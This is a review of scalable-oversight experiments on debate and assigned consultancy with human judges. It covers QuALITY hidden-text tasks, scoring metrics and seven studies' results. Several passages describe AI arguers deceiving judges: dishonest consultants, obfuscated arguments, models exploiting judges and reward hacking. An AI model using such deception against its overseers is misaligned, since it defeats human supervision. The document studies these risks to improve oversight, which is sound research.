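# Debate and consultancy with human judges: what the pooled experiments show

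## What do experiments on debate and consultancy measure?

Debate and consultancy are two ways of helping people judge answers they could not have worked out alone. In debate, two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is correct. In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser, who argues for one answer. AI safety researchers run experiments on both to study scalable oversight, the problem of how people can keep supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

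The problem comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training rewards a model for sounding truthful. Raters can check a summary of a news article against the article, but they mostly can't check a long proof in a field they never studied.

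### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The developer trains the agents by having them play against copies of themselves, much as the Go programs of the time learned. After training, nobody needs to hold the debate, because people only wanted the model's opening answer.

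"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees one line of argument instead of a full list of each place's merits, but two opponents chose that line, and each had every reason to raise the strongest point available. The hope is that this line can stand in for the whole tree of arguments that nobody has time to read.

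The case for debate depends on the central claim of *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the hope is that the game's equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) are ones where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and one concern it raises is a judge who already believes the falsehood. This is still a concern, because in the experiment behind *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), no kind of reasoning that the human judges relied on protected them from the biases under study.

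Part of the proposal's appeal is mathematical. Suppose a simple algorithm that can carry out only quick checks replaces the human judge. If it checks answers it is given, it can solve problems in the class called NP. If it judges a debate between two perfect debaters, it can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length. However, the honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies, and the experiments are meant to find out how people judge.

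### One question, two sessions

To test debate before AI systems outclass their judges, experimenters need to give the debaters some other advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested letting the debaters see something the judge cannot, so that they know more than the judge rather than think better. Many of the early studies did this with QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. A task in which the debaters can read the text but the judge can't is a hidden-text task.

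In an invented science-fiction story, a pilot called Mara turns her supply ship around just short of the colony that sent for it. The question is why she turns around. Answer A is that she is running out of fuel, and answer B is that she has realised the colony's distress call is a recording. The story supports B.

Under the rules that Michael and colleagues used, the judge starts by writing down a probability for each answer, here 50% each. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, of up to 750 characters each. Up to 250 of those characters may be verified quotes, which the system certifies as copied word for word from the story. Debater A quotes a line in which Mara sees the fuel gauge drop below a third. Debater B quotes one in which she hears the same cough at the same point in every repetition of the call. The judge moves to 65% for B and asks A why a third of a tank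 wouldn't be enough. A answers that Mara needs all of it to get home. B can show that this is false, because a few pages earlier Mara reckons that a third of a tank would take her out and back twice. The judge goes to 90% for B and ends the debate. The central claim depends on such a line usually existing, the honest debater finding it, and the judge believing it.

In assigned consultancy, a single consultant replaces the two debaters, and the experimenter randomly gives the consultant one of the two answers to defend, with equal probability. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate. Suppose the consultant is assigned answer A and cites the fuel gauge, as in the debate. The judge asks how much fuel the trip home takes. The consultant says that the story is vague on this and quotes Mara worrying about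 the tank. The judge doesn't know about the line on going out and back twice, and the consultant has no reason to mention it. The judge settles on a 70% probability for A, the wrong answer.

Studies differ in how they limit the length of the exchange. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, but deducted a few points for each extra round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the number of rounds at three and capped the whole transcript at 900 words. They also ran an interactive version in which the judge could question the debaters between rounds.

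### Why the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time

The 50/50 experiments randomly assign the consultant the wrong answer in half of sessions, partly to give consultancy the same baseline as debate. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without supervising anything. In debate, somebody argues for each answer, so a judge with nothing else to go on gets 50%. Random assignment brings consultancy down to the same 50%, so any accuracy above that has to come from what happened in the session. One of the researchers behind the experiments gave this as the main reason in a reply to an online post, Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), and added that the split was never a proposal for answering questions in practice.

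The other reason is that Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. A model that learned from fallible raters may sometimes argue persuasively for something false because raters rewarded that, and it is hard to say how often this happens. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters make it happen at a known rate. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real RLHF model may be right more than half the time.

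Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue more bluntly that a win for debate over assigned consultancy is much the same as finding that people do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. This perhaps overlooks that a judge can cross-examine a lying consultant and sometimes catch it out, and how often that works is worth knowing. But the comparison does make debate look better than it is. It also doesn't test whether people who know a system is usually right may stop checking it, a danger that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set out to study in *Confirmation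 bias*.

### Choosing what to compare debate with

Assigned consultancy is one of several possible comparisons, and "debate works" means something different under each.

| Comparison | What the judge has to go on | What a higher score for debate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | The question and the two answers, with no arguments or advice | The debaters' arguments carry useful information |
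| Assigned consultancy | One consultant, who defends the wrong answer half the time | An opponent helps when the adviser is unreliable |
| Double consultancy | Two consultants for opposing answers, neither of whom sees the other's arguments | Rebuttal adds something to merely hearing both sides |
| Open consultancy | One consultant, who chooses which answer to defend | Debate beats an adviser of the ordinary kind |
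| Full access | The source text itself | Debate beats reading the text, which nobody expects; this serves as a ceiling |

The unaided baseline is demanding when the judge can see everything the debaters see. On a hidden-text task it is very easy to beat, because the unaided judge has no text and almost any honest quotation is an improvement. Studies also measure it in different ways. Khan and colleagues gave only the question and answers to separate judges, whom they call naive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and used the first answer as that judge's baseline.

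Open consultancy is closest to how people use AI systems now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. "Open consultancy" has two meanings. Roger means a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible, with the judge's approval as its reward. He reasons that if the truth is easier to argue for, such training pushes even a deceptive model towards it. Kenton and colleagues did not train a consultant. They used only those of their existing consultancy transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given by itself.

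Critics challenged a condition on which Roger's argument depends. If the judge finds the best case for the false answer just as convincing as the best case for the true one, the judge is still right half the time under random assignment. But a deceptive consultant who can choose which answer to defend can pick the false one on every question. Roger accepts this and replies that anyone who knew a question was like that should toss a coin instead of consulting the AI.

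Debate also has open versions. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one debater defends the answer it would choose itself and the other must argue the opposite side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a more open version, in which one model proposes an answer and a critic is free to agree with it.

### Accuracy, the gap recovered and calibration

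Judge accuracy is the share of judgments that pick the answer marked correct. In assigned consultancy, it is an average over sessions where the consultant argues for the correct answer and sessions where the consultant argues for an incorrect one. Suppose the two are equally common, and judges side with a correct consultant 90% of the time and with an incorrect one 40% of the time. They are then right in 60% of the sessions with an incorrect consultant, and their overall accuracy is 75%. Judges who believed every consultant would score 50%.

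In open formats the adviser is usually right, so a judge who always agrees scores well on plain accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1 instead, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right answers and wrong ones.

Most studies report an accuracy difference in percentage points, debate minus the comparison. But ten points mean one thing when the judge started at 50% and another when the judge started at 85%, so it can help to express the result as a share of the performance gap recovered:

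(accuracy under the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with full access − unaided accuracy)

If unaided judges get 50% right, judges of a debate 80%, and judges who can read the text 90%, debate has recovered 30 of a possible 40 points, or 75% of the gap. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges got 48% right unaided, 76% under debate and 92.5% with the text, so debate recovered a little over 60% of the gap.

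The share recovered depends on both the unaided score and the full-access score. If full access in the invented case had given 95% instead of 90%, the same debates would have recovered 67%. For human judges, the full-access score is often an estimate. Khan and colleagues took theirs, 89%, from the people who built the question set, and treated it as a lower bound. Michael and colleagues estimated about 92.5% from their debaters' opinions on whether the official answers were right. When the two scores are close, small errors change the share recovered a lot. With 80% unaided and 90% with full access, an error of two points in the debate result changes it by 20 percentage points.

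Accuracy also doesn't reflect how sure the judge was. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure. Calibration matters because a supervisor could discard such a judge's doubtful verdicts and keep the rest. A common summary is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, averaged over all questions, so lower scores are better.

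The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both a judge's calibration and how much the judge knows. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. One always claims 80% confidence and scores 0.16, while the other always claims 99% and scores about 0.20 because of overconfidence. A third judge, who says 50% to everything, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and scores 0.25. Khan and colleagues cite lower Brier scores as a sign that debate improves calibration, but higher accuracy alone would also have lowered them. Michael and colleagues use the expected calibration error, which isolates calibration better. It sorts judgments into bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band.

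### From a right verdict to an honest model

Irving and colleagues wanted to use the judge's verdicts as a training signal. In most of the experiments, researchers hold debates and count the correct verdicts without training a model on them. Kenton and colleagues describe this measure as a proxy for what people in the field want to know.

In the 2018 game, neither agent has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer anyway, and Irving and colleagues explained why. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. But an experiment can only show that honesty beats the particular liars it tests. Michael and colleagues concede that a dishonest strategy may exist that would break debate but that their debaters never found. Kenton and colleagues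 used models that developers had fine-tuned for honesty, among other things, and suspect that this may have hampered the ones assigned to deceive.

Sudhir and colleagues think that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this purpose. They imagine a protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's fairly truthful models, this protocol would score very well on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight. They propose measuring the model's incentive to be truthful instead. Their measure is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, minus the same quantity when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, a modest incentive to be truthful. If the judge always believes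 the model, the difference is zero. This measure is roughly equivalent to judge accuracy in a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, but the two can differ in consultancy.

There is little direct evidence on debate training, and what exists is recent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) with debate training than with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

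Even if judges reached the right verdict every time, the experiments would leave some things unmeasured. The test questions have clear right answers, as the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, but many questions people want help with do not. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a formal model to explore another possibility. A debater usually has several ways to win and can choose among them for what else they convey to the judge. The judge can then reach the right verdict but come away with a slanted impression of some other matter.

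## Which human-judge studies exist, and how were they run?

A study counts if people did the judging, each question had an answer marked correct in advance, each side had an advocate, and the researchers compared the outcome with some other way of informing the judge. Advocates need not rebut each other, so double consultancy counts. Seven papers from April 2022 to October 2026 qualify.

The table below leaves out some similar experiments. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants checked a model's answers through online research, and nobody argued for the alternative. The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had human judges but was designed to study their biases.

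There seems to be no published systematic review of these experiments, and the seven papers covered here were not collected through one. The papers often cite each other, which helps in finding studies, but their citation lists are incomplete. Carro and colleagues, the most recent of the seven, name five of the other six in their summary of earlier debate work but omit Recchia and colleagues. This set could easily be missing an experiment that none of the seven cites, or one that researchers never wrote up because it produced no notable result.

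### The physics debates at OpenAI

The earliest human debates in this line of research, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported from OpenAI in 2020, fall outside the rule. As Michael and colleagues describe them, people debated mostly simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many from the book *Thinking Physics*. A recursive structure broke arguments into smaller ones to save the judge's time. The debaters had no source text to quote, and the judge couldn't question them. The experiments were small and were meant to find the limits of debate when both sides argue as well as possible. Michael and colleagues mention no comparison protocol.

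These debates exposed a problem that Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with many parts. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say with confidence which part contains the mistake. For example, the argument might be a forty-step derivation concluding that some arrangement of weights and pulleys gains energy with every turn. The honest debater knows that this is impossible but doesn't find the bad step in time, and the derivation might look to the judge much like a sound one.

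Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, though they note that the two set-ups were very different. Perhaps the problem is unlikely to arise when both sides can quote from a short story. If so, the later experiments provide less evidence than we would like about the concern raised by the first ones.

### From skimmed stories to COVID-19 claims

The earliest qualifying papers came from New York University. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired freelance writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to QuALITY questions. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds with the arguments, some excerpts and the story itself. Neither argument replied to the other, which the researchers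 suspected was a weakness. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid new writers to rebut the old arguments and gave judges up to five minutes.

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge ask questions and introduced assigned consultancy. The debaters were humans in one arm of their study and GPT-4 in the other. Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and the consultancy but had only language models argue. For each turn, the system generated 16 drafts and kept the one another model rated most persuasive.

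Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied whether debate helps people who already have opinions. They used claims about COVID-19 and recruited equal numbers of judges with mainstream views and judges who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Carro and colleagues studied a similar question using scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time, then let them chat with it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Half the participants first read an argument for each answer.

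In the table, a dash marks a missing figure. Some counts are calculated from figures in the papers. For instance, Michael and colleagues report an average of 1.45 human debates per question, which works out to 107 questions.

| Study | Task | Who argues | Judges and selection | Judges' pay | Access to source | Rounds and limits | Time per judgment | Feedback | Compared with | Judges / questions / judgments |
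|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | QuALITY | 14 freelance writers | Mechanical Turk workers who passed a reading test | $0.15, plus $0.40 if right | Whole story, timed | One argument per side, up to 500 characters, with 1–3 excerpts | 90 seconds at most, plus 30 to submit | After each answer | Story with excerpts; story alone | 194 / 1,472 released / 3 per question in each condition |
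| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | QuALITY, reused from the single-turn study | Earlier arguments, plus rebuttals by new writers | Best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot | Bonus or deduction, scaled by confidence | Whole story, timed | One argument and one rebuttal per side | 5 minutes at most | After each question | Story with excerpts | 16 / – / – |
| Michael and colleagues, human arm | QuALITY science fiction | The participants themselves | 12 university debaters, 6 researchers, 1 other student | Hourly pay; leaderboard | Quotes only | Judge decides when to stop; 750 characters per debater's turn, 1,500 per consultant's | No limit | After each session | Assigned consultancy | Up to 19 / 107 in debate, 61 in consultancy / 154 and 96 |
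| Michael and colleagues, AI arm | QuALITY science fiction | GPT-4 | Same pool | Same | Quotes only | Same | No limit | After each session | Assigned consultancy | Up to 19 / 75 in debate, 76 in consultancy / 87 and 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY science fiction | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 21 of 30 workers from the platform Pareto | $35 an hour | Quotes only | 3 rounds; 150 words per debater's turn, 300 per consultant's | Roughly 9 minutes | In training only | Assigned consultancy; unaided baseline | 21 / 47 / 953 |
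| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o, with web sources | 68 of 650 people screened on Prolific; 51 of the 68 for debate | – | Cited evidence | 3 rounds | About 11 minutes | – | Assigned consultancy; judge's first answer | 68 / 121 / 448 and 448 |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Law, medicine, Lojban | An OpenAI model | Prolific participants who passed comprehension checks | £18.16 a session; possible £6 bonus | No source text | One argument per side, then open chat | About 7 minutes | – | Chat without the two arguments | 192 / 192 / 768 |
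| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | Prolific participants with English as first language | – | No source text | 3 rounds, up to 100 words per turn | – | – | Assigned consultancy; judge's first answer | 507 / 100 / 507 |

### Two answers and a lot of science fiction

Every task in the table offers the judge two answers. QuALITY questions originally have four, but the researchers kept only the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers, which gives the dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend. The judge knows that one of the two answers is right. Someone consulting an AI system can't assume that, and none of these designs deliberately covers the case where both answers are wrong.

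Five of the eight rows describe experiments that use QuALITY, whose stories are mostly science fiction. Most of the stories that Khan and colleagues used date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges will have read them and general knowledge doesn't help. In Michael and colleagues' data, judges began 91% of debates giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. QuALITY is therefore a clean test of what the arguments contribute, but it doesn't show how judges who already have a view would respond.

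Khan and colleagues also chose QuALITY because a long story has enough ambiguous material for a model to keep defending a wrong answer. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, language models told to defend a wrong answer tended to concede or point out the errors in their own case, which revealed the right answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues had first tried debate on other question sets, without hiding anything from the judge, and mostly found no benefit with language-model judges. Because they chose QuALITY partly for its ability to sustain a debate, good results on it are weaker evidence about other tasks than good results on a randomly chosen task would be.

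### Who the judges were

Carro and colleagues required the least of their judges, who were recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and judged a single session each. Khan and colleagues required the most, with a week of training, a week of filtering and five weeks of trial experiments before the final test. Their judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or a little over nine minutes per judgment, whereas Mechanical Turk workers in the single-turn study had a minute and a half.

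The researchers also filtered their judges in different ways. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues kept the half of their pilot judges who performed best when they could see the passage. Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided selecting judges by accuracy, because a real supervisor wouldn't have an answer key for the hard questions. Instead, they dropped workers who agreed least with the others or who wrote poor explanations. When they later ranked the workers by accuracy, the order was much the same. Results from such groups are probably closer to what trained supervisors could achieve than to what the public would.

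In Michael and colleagues' study, six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team. The platform hid who was debating until the session was over, but it couldn't hide whether the session was a debate or a consultancy. A researcher who hopes that debate will outperform consultancy might unintentionally judge debates more carefully. There is no sign that this happened, but the design can't rule it out.

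The arguers' incentives also matter, because a test of debate needs dishonest arguers who try hard to persuade the judge. In the single-turn study, each time a judge picked an answer that a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect. Michael and colleagues ranked their debaters on separate leaderboards for honest and dishonest roles. The language models had no such incentives, only their instructions and, in Khan and colleagues' study, selection among their drafts.

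### The order in which judges met each protocol

Ideally, judges would be randomly assigned a protocol for each question. Khan and colleagues came close by rotating questions among the protocols so that each judge used all of them. Their unaided baseline is a weaker comparison because it came from a separate experiment three weeks later on 24 different questions. Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see the two arguments or not.

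Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June. By the time they held regular feedback sessions, participants were experienced at debate but still learning how to handle a consultant. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, all 68 judges did consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well, so the debate judges were more practised and more carefully chosen. Both designs tend to favour debate, and in both studies some of the gap between protocols could come from the judges rather than the protocol.

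### Seven papers are fewer than seven independent tests

Samuel Bowman of New York University is an author of four of the seven papers and of the QuALITY question set. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, is also an author of Rahman and colleagues' paper. Only the papers by Recchia and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues share no authors with the rest. Overlapping authors are normal in a young field and no reason for distrust, but researchers can repeat the same design habits from paper to paper without noticing.

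The studies also share materials. The two-turn study reused the single-turn study's questions and arguments, so a weak argument in the first would also weaken the second. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues drew on the same pool of hard questions about science-fiction stories, with similar filters. Some questions probably appear in both studies, because the pool isn't large. Khan and colleagues, who allowed only one question per story, ended up with 200 that human judges could use.

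Assigned consultancy spread in the same way. Khan and colleagues took it from Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues modelled their protocols and prompts on both earlier papers, and Carro and colleagues used it again. If assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline, as its critics think, it makes debate look better than it should in all four papers, and their agreement wouldn't correct for that.

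Judgments within each study are also clustered, since those that share a judge or a question tend to resemble each other. Khan and colleagues' 953 judgments came from 21 people and 47 questions, so each question came up about 20 times, and one odd question or careless judge affects many judgments. Carro and colleagues avoided repeated judges, but their questions all belong to ten general topics. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their standard tests assume independent sessions, while their data include several questions per story and repeated debates on the same question.

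### Which studies committed to a plan in advance

Recchia and colleagues preregistered their first study, publishing their hypotheses, planned analyses and rules for excluding participants beforehand. It seems to be the only preregistered study of the group. They later corrected logical errors in the plan and added simpler statistical models because some of the planned ones wouldn't run properly. The plan is public, so readers can see what changed.

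Khan and colleagues ran seven trial experiments, changing the prompts, models and word limits between them, and saved 47 new questions for the final test. Saving questions keeps researchers from tuning a protocol to the test, though they can still choose among analyses after seeing the results. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief. They recruited 507 but split them across five conditions, with roughly 100 in each.

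## Does debate beat consultancy when the judge cannot read the source text?

In two experiments where human judges could not read the source text, they were right about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after assigned consultancy. The debaters and consultants were people in Michael and colleagues' experiment and language models in Khan and colleagues'. But when Michael and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-4 in both roles, debate gave no advantage.

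### People arguing about science fiction

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, 250 with people arguing and 163 with GPT-4. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the judge could see at most 1.8% of a story from the quotes in one round.

A judge's score for a session was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge chose. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gives each of two answers 50% scores −1, and a judge who puts 90% on one answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong. This heavily penalizes overconfidence, and judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. The researchers set the deduction so that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from another round that raised this to 92%.

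| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| People | Assigned consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Assigned consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

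When the debaters and consultants were human, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debate accuracy was 8.5 points below the 92.5% that the researchers took as the ceiling for these questions. Judges varied a lot in skill. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and every judge in the top half scored at least 90%.

The 74% accuracy for consultancy averages sessions with honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If the assignments split evenly, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest, slightly more often than in debates. So debate's whole advantage came from the sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer, as critics of assigned consultancy would expect.

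One question from the study shows how an opponent's evidence can change a judge's mind. In a spy story called "The Cool War", a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge had to decide whether he wanted to use them as scapegoats (the correct answer) or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. In the consultancy, the consultant defended the second answer with a quote in which Pashkov welcomes any disturbance close to the United States, and the judge got the question wrong. In the debate, the dishonest debater opened with much the same case, and the judge gave that answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, where it incriminates them. The judge ended up 99% confident in the correct answer. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it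 doesn't show how often this happens.

Debates were also shorter than consultancies. Michael and colleagues put them at 68% of the length, which is the ratio of the average number of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). The difference in text was smaller, because two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters of argument in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy. Debates quoted much less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies. The researchers suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims and so needs quotes, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it.

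Debate looks less impressive under the judges' own scoring rule. A judge who said 50% at the start and left would always score −1. Judges of human debates did only slightly better, averaging −0.89, and judges in the other three conditions did worse than −1. Michael and colleagues attribute the low scores to the penalty for extra rounds. The penalty can't fully explain the scores in human consultancy, where it averaged at most 0.2 and judges would have scored no better than −1.04 without it. If those judges had said 74% for their favoured answer every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. Confident mistakes seem to account for the difference, since a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores below −6.

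### How firm is the ten-point difference?

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04, meaning that if the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Their percentages correspond to 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. Recalculating from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 21 percentage points for the difference. If one more debate verdict had been wrong, p would have been 0.06.

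The p-value also assumes that the sessions were independent, which they weren't, and that the conditions differed only in the protocol. The researchers tested these assumptions in an appendix.

One concern is that a few easy or hard stories settled the result. If the choice of question largely decides the outcome, repeated sessions on the same question should tend to end the same way, and verdicts should vary less within a question than across the whole set. Human debates showed no sign of this, with a variance of 0.13 overall and 0.15 within questions. But the check is weak because questions averaged only 1.45 debates each, so more than half had just one and couldn't contribute.

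They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct verdict and allows for some judges being better than others, both in general and at a particular protocol. In this model, the odds of a correct verdict in human consultancy are about half those in human debate. A typical judge would be correct roughly 75% of the time in consultancy and 86% in debate. The p-value rises slightly, to 0.0487. Because the model accounts for differences between judges, this result makes it less likely that debate did better only because better judges happened to do more of the debates.

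The model does not adjust for the question, who was arguing or how much practice people had had. Practice is probably the most serious omission. The late start of consultancy favoured debate, as the previous section explained, but it might also have helped consultancy, because by then the longer-serving judges had spent months weighing quotes from stories they hadn't read. The researchers also hired different people over the spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others. Only collecting debate and consultancy sessions over the same period would have resolved these problems.

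Michael and colleagues also don't report the comparison without the six judges who were members of the research team. Adjusting for each judge's skill doesn't rule out that those six tried harder in debates. The result is so close to the usual significance threshold that even a small effect of that kind would matter. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can help, but we can't learn much from it alone about how large the benefit is.

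### When GPT-4 argued instead

With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The sample was small, and a recalculated 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. The result makes a large advantage for debate unlikely in that setting, but it doesn't show that the protocols are equally good. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* omits the GPT-4 result when it says that the early experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, found judges to be less accurate under consultancy.

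The most likely reason debate showed no advantage over consultancy is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. In the study's feedback sessions, judges shared ways to detect the model's lies, such as asking about the other answer or asking for a summary of the whole story, which often exposed them. An honest consultant could never prove its honesty in the same way, because the judge could always suspect a lie that hadn't been found yet.

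GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It supplied about a third as much new quoted material per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for the human debaters. An opponent adds little if it doesn't expose lies, and there were few convincing lies to expose in these debates.

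Michael and colleagues warn that their prompts may not have elicited GPT-4's best performance, and that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it poor at lying. The result also comes from a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how well a later model would deceive a judge.

### A larger experiment with better-prepared models

In the main test that Khan and colleagues ran over four weeks from 20 December 2023, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues found about the same gap with human debaters, but Khan and colleagues' result is based on 953 judgments, almost four times as many, and a better design. They rotated the questions among the protocols, so a careless judge or a confusing question would tend to lower accuracy in both debate and consultancy. Their system also generated a new transcript for each judgment,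 so one unusually bad debate couldn't mislead several judges.

The word limit also rules out the amount of text as an explanation for debate's advantage. In the earliest trials, debates may have contained more text than consultancies because two debaters were writing. In the main test, the consultant could write as much per turn as both debaters together. If anything, this favours an honest consultant, who has twice as much room to argue for the right answer as an honest debater.

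Judges who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time, so debate seems to have added 28 points. However, this baseline came from different questions, which may have been easier or harder to guess. People can also do better than chance on QuALITY questions without seeing any of the source text, presumably because the wording of the answers hints at which one is correct. Michael and colleagues found that judges nearly always started out about 50% confident in each answer, but if forced to guess, those judges might still have been right more than half the time.

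If 60% is the floor and 89% the ceiling, debate recovered 97% of the gap and consultancy recovered 62%. But 89% is a lower bound on the ceiling, and if the true ceiling were 95%, debate would have recovered 80% of the gap.

### Seven trials before the test

The seven trial experiments before the main test used the same judges and produced 2,362 judgments. In one of them, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Debate beat consultancy in all six experiments that included both. Judges' accuracy in debates that they only read ranged from 86% to 92% across the seven experiments.

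The seven tests used the same judges and drew their questions from one pool of stories, so they aren't independent replications. The researchers also kept changing the set-up to try to make the models more persuasive. Still, it is reassuring that the advantage persisted through these changes and appeared again on questions nobody had used for tuning.

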